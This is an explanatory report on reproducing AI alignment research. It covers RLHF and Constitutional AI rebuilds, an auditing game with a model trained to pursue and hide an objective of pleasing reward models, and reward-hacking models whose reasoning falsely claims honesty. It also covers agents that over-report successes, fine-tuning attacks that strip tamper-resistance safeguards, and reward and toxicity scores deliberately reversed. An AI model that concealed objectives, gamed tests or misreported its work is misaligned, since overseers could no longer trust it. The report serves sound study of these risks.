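OpenAI published a second RLHF study in 2020, on summarising Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it using OpenAI's published data, but with new code and different starting models. That makes it a replication, although they call it a reproduction. They used Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds.

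The reproduction confirmed the main finding that larger models gained more from RLHF. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The rebuild depended on details of how a summary's end is marked. Programs often use one special token both to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens. They also noticed that the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within 48 tokens, and inferred that OpenAI had given a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker. The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless.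 Without OpenAI's released weights, the researchers would have had less evidence of how OpenAI trained its model.

Two of the runs with the smallest model earned a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. Someone who compared only the reward curves would have picked these two runs as the best. The reward model was probably the cause. At this size, it agreed with GPT-3.5 about which summary was better only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% at the larger sizes.

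### Rebuilding methods without the developer's code

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback replaces human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic published the principles and prompts but no training code, so outsiders who want to test the method have to write their own.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, rebuilt Anthropic's Constitutional AI method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's, which had about 52 billion parameters. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions and gave it harmful questions from Anthropic's data. For each answer, the program picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise the answer, then rewrite it. Zhang trained the model on about 10,000 of the rewritten answers. The new model then answered each harmful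 question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices for a final round of training with DPO, whereas Anthropic had trained a reward model and used PPO.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Scores on a test of general conversation fell by 9.8%, which fits Anthropic's finding that making a model more harmless makes it somewhat less helpful. The model also began to end some answers by repeating polite closing lines over and over, which Zhang traced to strings of repeated emojis in the rewritten answers. This fault may explain part of the lost helpfulness, because scores fell by only 3% on the first turn of a conversation but by 19% on the second.

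Zhang concludes that models can improve themselves in this way only if they are large enough. One small model trained on uncleaned data is weak evidence for that, and Zhang did not test whether removing the emojis would fix the problem. The result does support the narrower claim that the method makes a small model less harmful, at least with GPT-4o as judge.

Developers have disclosed even less about character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*, with code, data and trained models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as "loving" or "sarcastic". They had a larger model answer prompts in character, then used DPO to train three small models to prefer those answers to their own. Finally, they trained each small model on 12,000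 reflections and conversations it had generated in its new persona.

To see whether this worked, the researchers let each model choose which of two traits to express, over many pairs, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the models had converged on similar characters. This is good evidence that the open method works. It can't confirm anything about the methods Anthropic or OpenAI use, because neither company has published enough detail to compare.

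### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover what a model was secretly trying to do. One team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. The model learned 52 such behaviours, including adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then received the model and a sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely, Anthropic told each team about one of the behaviours and asked for its root cause. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

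Outsiders could not check any of this because the model was a version of Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model and released its weights and training data so that anyone could use it to test auditing methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The replication was not independent, because it appeared on Anthropic's blog and three of its authors had also worked on the original.

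| Step | Original | Open replication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Teaching the model about flaws in reward models | Invented documents describing the flaws, each with a tag in front | The same documents without the tag |
| Training it to exploit the flaws | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | DPO on pairs of answers that exploit more and fewer flaws |
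| Training it to hide this | Reinforcement learning | DPO on pairs of answers that conceal and reveal the objective |
| Search for the objective | Game with four human teams | Automated questioning and a brief look inside the model |

The researchers used DPO because open-source support for reinforcement learning was limited. The change made the replication easier to repeat, but a different result could come from the training method or the model.

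The researchers had to show that the model had learned a general objective and not just a list of odd habits. The invented documents described all 52 flaws, but the researchers kept five of them out of the DPO data. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of these five and for each of five others that the model had practised, and another AI model judged whether the answers exploited the flaw. DPO increased exploitation of both groups, so the model was applying what it had read to cases that nobody had rewarded. Supervised training on the high-scoring answers alone increased the practised behaviours but made the others rarer than before.

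A harder test gave a weaker result. The researchers described a new preference in a news article and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model with the objective of pleasing reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. The gap between the two cases widened by 11 percentage points during training in the Haiku model, but only slightly in Llama, with largely overlapping margins of error. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless describe the objective as internalised. The held-out behaviours partly support this, but the model had read about all of them in training. The news-article test, which used preferences new to the model, provides only slight evidence of a general objective.

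To test concealment, the researchers had Claude question the model in 100 runs after each stage of training. The model often revealed its objective after the earlier stages, but almost never after the last one, even when Claude already had that information. Two techniques that make a model write in a voice other than the assistant's also failed, though they had produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. A researcher testing such techniques could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model they used.

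Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that another company had trained on the ordinary Llama model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active wherever the model exploited a flaw, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers ran no auditing game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the answer. The headline result, that three of four teams succeeded, has not yet been retested.

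### Results that shrank

In 2025, researchers reported that training GPT-4o on insecure computer code led it to give hostile answers to a wide range of questions unrelated to code. These answers included talk of harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted an effect only when the insecure version was significantly worse. This separates emergent misalignment from the damage that any extra training can do. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed.

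The original figures may also have been too high. The best-known ones came from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Rerunning the eight questions would have confirmed the 20% without revealing how they were selected. The effect also depends on the amount of training. In five of the seven open-model runs that showed it, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

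Anthropic reported a related effect from reinforcement learning. Its models learned to cheat on coding tasks by tricking the tests, which researchers call reward hacking, and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. The training system was private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and software. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the cheating replicated well. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only read about the hacks in earlier training, two of the four did.

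The wider misbehaviour was weaker and less consistent. In the second setup, cheating models averaged between 6% and 13% on the misalignment tests, and most of the increase came from a single test about framing a colleague. The team had to use different models and coding tasks, and it corrected the graders, which had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment. Any of these changes could explain the weaker result, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which without its models and training system. In a result Anthropic had not described, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often falsely presented their solutions as honest.

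Other work casts doubt on what these tests measure. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, reports training models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. By the usual scoring, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, about the same as the 4% an earlier study found after training on deliberately harmful code. The paper concludes that harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, but the score may instead pick up strangeness in general. Either way, a score of 5% does not show that harmful training data made a model malicious.

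*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar problem with the apparent cure. A few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately and permanently, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### AI agents that replicate papers

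All of these projects took skilled people a lot of work, and AI agents can now do some of it. In *PaperBench*, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The original authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent at the time, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%.

Rerunning released code has proved easier. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, another test, no agent scored above 21% in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and the maintainers declared the test solved. However, CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work.

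In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers from a 2025 conference as they found them. They chose one central result from each paper, in the version that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the claim, and gave four agents whatever the papers' authors had released.

| What the paper's authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
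| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The agents' most common error was to reimplement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Most of the successful runs used the paper's own main program, so they mainly confirm that the code produces the published number. The agents' reports were unreliable. One agent reported 43 successes when a separate AI auditor confirmed only 10, and another reported 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so it probably understates what the best agents can do.

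Stronger models still often fail to fully reproduce papers outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The graders delete an agent's results, rerun its program from the beginning and score only the new output. The best average score was 59%, but the best agent fully reproduced just 13 papers. These tasks involve specialised scientific simulators, which alignment research rarely needs, so the scores are better evidence of how often partial success falls short of full reproduction than of how agents would do on an alignment paper.

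The cost of a first check has fallen. Salunkhe and colleagues spent about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction, not counting the auditing. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to use their agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. One confirmed problem was a loss function that differed between the theory and the code.

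Settling disagreements still takes human time. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, and reviewers found that some of the supposed refutations were themselves wrong. An agent's failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper, since the agents in Salunkhe and colleagues' study usually failed even when they had everything they needed. They did worst on the papers that required the most computing, where one of 48 attempts succeeded and the attempts together used only 6% of the available computing time. So far, agents have mainly saved effort on results that were already fairly easy to check.

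## What happens when outsiders test a claimed safeguard

An outside test goes further than rerunning the original experiments because it checks a claim under conditions the authors did not choose. It covers much less than an audit of a developer's whole safety case, but outsiders can test a safeguard without anyone's permission once the code and weights are public.

Tamper resistance is a good example because several teams published protected models that other teams then tried to break. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. A little fine-tuning usually undoes the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters and monitors outside it, so the protection has to be in the weights.

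### What TAR's authors claimed

One of the best-known attempts is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied mainly to knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The method has two stages. The first applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles how the model represents the dangerous topics internally. In the second, the training program plays the attacker. It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples), measures how well the safeguard held, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

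$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The first term is small when the simulated attacks fail, which for dangerous knowledge means that the model's predictions on the topic stay as uncertain as possible. The second is small when the model keeps its other abilities, and the two λs set the balance.

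The researchers tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing gets 25% right. On biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With an earlier method, RMU, it scored 31.2% before the same attacks and averaged 64.9% after them. TAR did even better on chemical and cyber security, where scores stayed below 29% on average. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points. A second version, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the ordinary model.

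This was a serious test by the standards of the field. The team added attacks as it found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR, reported that some kinds of fine-tuning still worked better than others, and released its code and models. But the headline figure of 35.2% is an average, and an attacker cares about the best result. That average could result from 21 of the 26 attacks achieving nothing and the other five bringing accuracy back to about 65%.

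The current version of the paper claims resistance to "hundreds" of fine-tuning steps. The first version claimed up to 5,000.

### What changed when another team repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) set out to check that earlier claim. The team, from Princeton and Google, tested the weights that TAR's developers had published, along with those of another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

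Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the two defences, RepNoise and TAR, were claimed to withstand. They first tested the effect of randomness alone. RepNoise's original code had no randomness, so every run gave the same result, and the team used it to reproduce the published result. They then varied the order of the training data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the worst run left the model protected by RepNoise about as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR had the same problem. Its published figures fell within the range of the new runs, but for each of three attacks from the original paper, the most successful run brought biosecurity accuracy above 60%. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%.

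Other small changes weakened both defences and made the attacks more reliable. The team replaced each defence's own fine-tuning program with a widely used one and varied the settings slightly.

They also found a fault in the first TAR release that required no tampering. When they presented the same questions in a different format and read the model's full answers, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The TAR team had meanwhile discovered that biology text had contaminated the data they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they released a second version without that text. This version no longer had the format problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

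The team then gave both releases a wider range of tests than the original paper had used:

| Test | Unprotected | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
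| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a high value suggests garbled writing. The TAR paper measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the damage looks tolerable. But a model can choose the right answers without being able to write a coherent paragraph, and the protected model's performance had nearly collapsed on tasks that need a written solution. The model had also become more likely to answer harmful requests outside the areas TAR was protecting, possibly because the extra training had weakened its original tendency to refuse.

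When TAR did withstand an attack, Qi and colleagues traced its success to instability in the attacker's training run. The knowledge was still in the model and could be recovered. A defence that works by destabilising one way of training may do nothing against another.

They advise claiming less for such defences and saying exactly which modifications a safeguard should survive, but they don't conclude that the defences are worthless. They compare this with the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, but buyers can still use it. A model developer could likewise claim only that a safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning by users who mean no harm. That would be useful because such users often remove safeguards by accident.

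### Testing many models in the same way

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a toolkit that runs the same tests on any open-weight model, and used it on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of modification, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and modification, a program ran 40 trials to search for the settings that made the model most harmful.

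They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives low scores to refusals and high scores to specific, convincing help. They counted a result only if the modified model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its general ability. In one unrestricted run, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

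Even with the limit, the worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added safeguards. For these, Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defenders had released, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain those five results.

TAR was again the partial exception, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the unprotected model. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, against 0.45 for the original, so legitimate users had a weaker model from the start. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who broke TAR ended up with a much weaker model than an attacker who broke ordinary Llama.

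*TamperBench* is better evidence about how TAR affects a model's usefulness than about TAR's main claim, because that claim was about missing knowledge and StrongREJECT measures whether a model will help with harmful requests. It is stronger evidence against defences that aim to protect refusals. Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, applied each to three models, and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Short trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that larger models are not protected either.

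### Counting examples and counting steps

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a review by 22 researchers, including contributors to TAR and to Qi's test. It says that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but that in tests by others the best safeguards last around several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) fail within dozens of steps.

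That comparison counts examples on one side and fine-tuning steps on the other. Each step uses a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples take only 625 steps with 16 examples per batch, or about 313 with 32. Some of the apparent gap could disappear if both sides used the same unit. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the published review does.

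The original claims and the outside results still differ. TAR's first version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the attacks in Qi's test lasted 1,000. RepNoise stated its claim in numbers of examples, and the outside test got a different result with the same data and settings. But readers can't learn much from comparing two defences by steps or examples unless they also know the batch size and what counted as breaking the safeguard.

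Developers of widely downloaded models rarely report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

### Why surviving many attacks proves little

These results have a simple logic behind them. Let *A* be every modification that an attacker could make within some stated limits, *T* the ones that testers tried, and *h*(*a*) the harmfulness of the model after modification *a*. Since *T* is only part of *A*,

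$$\max_{a\in T}h(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}h(a)$$

The worst result in a test is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, which more testing can raise but never lower. The 0.74 in *TamperBench* is strong evidence because each model's true figure can't be lower than the measured one. A low score after 26 attacks is much weaker evidence, because the 27th might succeed.

Suppose a tester draws 26 attacks at random and all of them fail. If each attack had a chance *p* of success, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)²⁶, which is still about 5% when *p* is 11%. So the test cannot confidently rule out an 11% success rate. An attacker needs only one success, and at that rate would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one in 20 random attempts.

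Even that calculation underestimates the risk, because it assumes that attackers, like the tester, choose attacks at random. An attacker can study the released weights and code, see why an attempt failed and choose the next one accordingly. The 11% applies only to attacks chosen the way the tester chose them.

Research on image classifiers went through all this earlier. Attackers can change an image so slightly that people don't notice, yet make a classifier mislabel it. They usually find the change by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The classifiers were still easy to fool, but the standard attacks could no longer find the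 way. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the limits on the attacker that each paper had set. (Carlini was later part of Qi's team as well.)

One of the two other defences trained the classifier on attacked images, much as TAR trains against simulated attackers, and the classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its developers' claims. Those claims set an exact limit on how far an attacker could change each pixel, and the developers had looked for signs that their attacks were failing for the wrong reasons. One such sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so a failure means that the attack is faulty and the test doesn't measure the defence.

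An attacker with unlimited fine-tuning could teach a model anything. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that each of 15 defences was designed against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains briefly. They then tested six of the defences on four models, continuing the fine-tuning to see whether the protection lasted. All 72 protected runs ended with a model more harmful than the one released, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. In one group of runs on Llama 3.1, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

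One of the six defences, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and some attacks made a model harmful only by damaging its abilities, which is the outcome certain defences are designed to produce. But defenders must commit to a safeguard before release, and attackers decide afterwards how long to train, so passing a test of fixed length doesn't show that a safeguard is durable. At a minimum, defenders should report how harmfulness changes during the attack and check whether it has levelled off by the end.

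### What it is worth to slow an attacker down

A defender can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, and that most attackers aren't experts. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removing it burdensome. *TamperBench* provides some evidence that this is possible. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a carefully tuned version of the Booster defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41, and the defence failed against the full attack on every model.

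It is unclear whether the extra burden would stop anyone. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost may therefore remain trivial even if a safeguard multiplies it by ten. Collecting suitable training data might be harder, but they say nobody knows how much of an obstacle it is.

### Filtering the training data

Another defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, whereas the defences so far try to suppress what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of key terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second model to check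 some of the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison, partly because outside testers had already found that it was fragile and damaged the model's other abilities.

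They also measured more carefully than most. They noticed that someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biosecurity questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The 45% that Qi and colleagues got from the first TAR release may therefore partly reflect good guessing, though the scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain that way.

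The filtering researchers themselves report that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model. According to Casper and colleagues' review, filtering has worked for broad scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

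### An outside test of the filtered models

The people who built the models produced the 10,000-step result and also released the models. In October 2026 another team, led by RepNoise's first author, reported a test. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that how little a model knows at release doesn't determine how fast it can learn.

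In their smallest example, *x* is either 1 or −1, and the right answer always equals *x*. A model predicts *ax*, and its developer releases it with *a* = 0. It then outputs 0 every time, so nobody can learn anything about the right answer from it. Its squared error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, which makes the model always right.

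A related property of large models is that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. An attacker can switch from one set to another with little computation and no new data. Rosati and colleagues did this with the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, then briefly fine-tuned each version on biosecurity questions, repeating the fine-tuning three times. The table gives the average accuracy after fine-tuning.

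| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in a faster-learning form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a slower-learning form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In the first two rows, filtering appears to help. In the third, the filtered model has caught up on the questions it was trained on. The last row is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the original claim, because an unfiltered model trained on all the dangerous text did slightly worse on held-out questions than the released filtered model.

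At one point Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written down. Their figures don't quite support that. On held-out questions, which better measure recovered knowledge, the faster-learning filtered model was 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although with three runs each the difference could be chance. They also trained for fewer than 300 steps on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 on scientific text, so the long-run result hasn't been retested. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, and accept that filtering may still slow an attacker down. They had not released their code at the time of the paper, so others could not yet rerun the test.

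The result undermines one common argument for filtering, that a model must be hard to teach because it has never seen the material. A claim that a filtered model is tamper-resistant, like the earlier claim about TAR, needs to be tested against attackers who choose the most favourable starting point.

Defenders have since tried to improve on filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers filtered medical text out of the training data, then used some of that text at regular intervals during training to push the model away from learning the subject. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The smallest model needed three times as much, and the advantage grew with model size.

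The twentyfold increase started from a very small figure. The filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, and the better-protected one after about 2.1 million, which is roughly 0.01% of the text originally used to train it. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models, a different subject and a different definition of recovery, and the contrast shows how much the result depends on such choices. Glarou and Jaggi also ran these tests themselves, and although they tuned the attacker's settings separately for each model, they tried only one kind of attack. Their code is public, so other teams can now try other kinds.

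## How released parts can be turned to harmful uses

Researchers tested TAR and RepNoise using published weights, and anyone who wants an unprotected model can download the same files. Alignment releases also pose risks beyond attacks on safeguards, because many of their parts are tools for telling good behaviour from bad, and people looking for bad behaviour can use them too.

A reward model ranks answers from best to worst, and the training program raises whatever score its programmer chooses. Someone can misuse a released reward model by reversing its scores, so that training favours the worst answers. They can also keep the training method and substitute their own standard of good behaviour, as a government does when it has a chatbot trained to refuse political questions.

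### The sign error of 2019

During its 2019 work on RLHF, OpenAI accidentally trained a model to write what its labellers liked least. The model was meant to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone, but someone reorganised part of the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI had instructed the labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

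A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to spot. Reversing the whole RLHF objective, *r* − β·KL, gives −*r* + β·KL, which pays the policy for drifting away from the starting model ρ. The best policy would then give the same answer every time, whichever one has the largest value of

$$-r(y)-\beta\log\rho(y)$$

Gibberish has a minute probability under ρ, which makes the second term very large, so gibberish wins.

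But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI does not give the algebra, but the natural reading is that the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out and left −*r* − β·KL. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi(y)\propto\rho(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$$

The intended policy differs only in that *r* has a plus sign. Both policies contain the factor ρ(*y*), which favours text the starting model might have written, so the output stayed fluent while its content went wrong.

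In the earlier example, the starting model gives two answers equally often, and A has a reward of 1 while B has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the intended policy gives B 27% of the time and the reversed policy gives it 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, those figures are about 0.005% and about 99.995%. A lighter penalty lets the reversed policy get as close to the worst answer as the intended policy gets to the best one.

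The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI suggested that a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker stop the production line, could have prevented it by letting any labeller halt the training. This implies that labellers saw the explicit text as it appeared. If so, when they rejected it as instructed, they only taught the reward model to score it lower, which made the reversed program favour it more.

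Nobody intended harm, and the rule against explicit text was sensible. But because the labellers had clear instructions about what to reject, the reversed program had a clear target. The more accurately a reward model recognises harmful text, the better a reversed program will generally be at producing it.

### A drug-discovery team reverses its toxicity score

A small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, later made the same kind of reversal on purpose. Its software proposes new molecules that might work as medicines and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how such software could be misused, which its staff had never considered. To find out, they changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

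In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including some known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning. The team neither made nor tested any of the molecules, and the software only predicted their toxicity, so *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement by King's College London, a co-author's university, overstates the result when it calls them highly toxic. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, points out, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, and that hazard does not depend on whether these molecules would work.

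The team reversed one function, and the rest of the software kept proposing plausible molecules, much as the KL penalty kept the text fluent despite OpenAI's bug.

This is a documented case of deliberate reversal, but it took place in a laboratory and its marginal risk is disputed. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. The objection is fair for known weapons, which a malicious person could look up. It is weaker for the new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be even more toxic, though nobody knows whether that prediction is right.

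The team left details of its approach out of the article. In his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more of them, and asks whether the work should have been done at all.

### What is known about each part

Most parts of an alignment release have some route to misuse, but the evidence that anyone has taken it varies a great deal.

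| Part | Route to misuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about refusal | Someone who has a model's weights can use knowledge of how it refuses to stop it refusing. | Documented on a large scale |
| Preference data | Someone can train a model on comparisons chosen to favour harmful answers. | Documented for data made for the purpose |
| Reward models | Someone can train a policy to seek low scores. | Shown in the laboratory, by accident |
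| Safety classifiers | An operator can train a filter to block political criticism instead of dangerous text. | Such filtering is reported, but not with a released classifier |
| Harmful-request test sets | An attacker can use the questions as ready-made practice material. | Argued |
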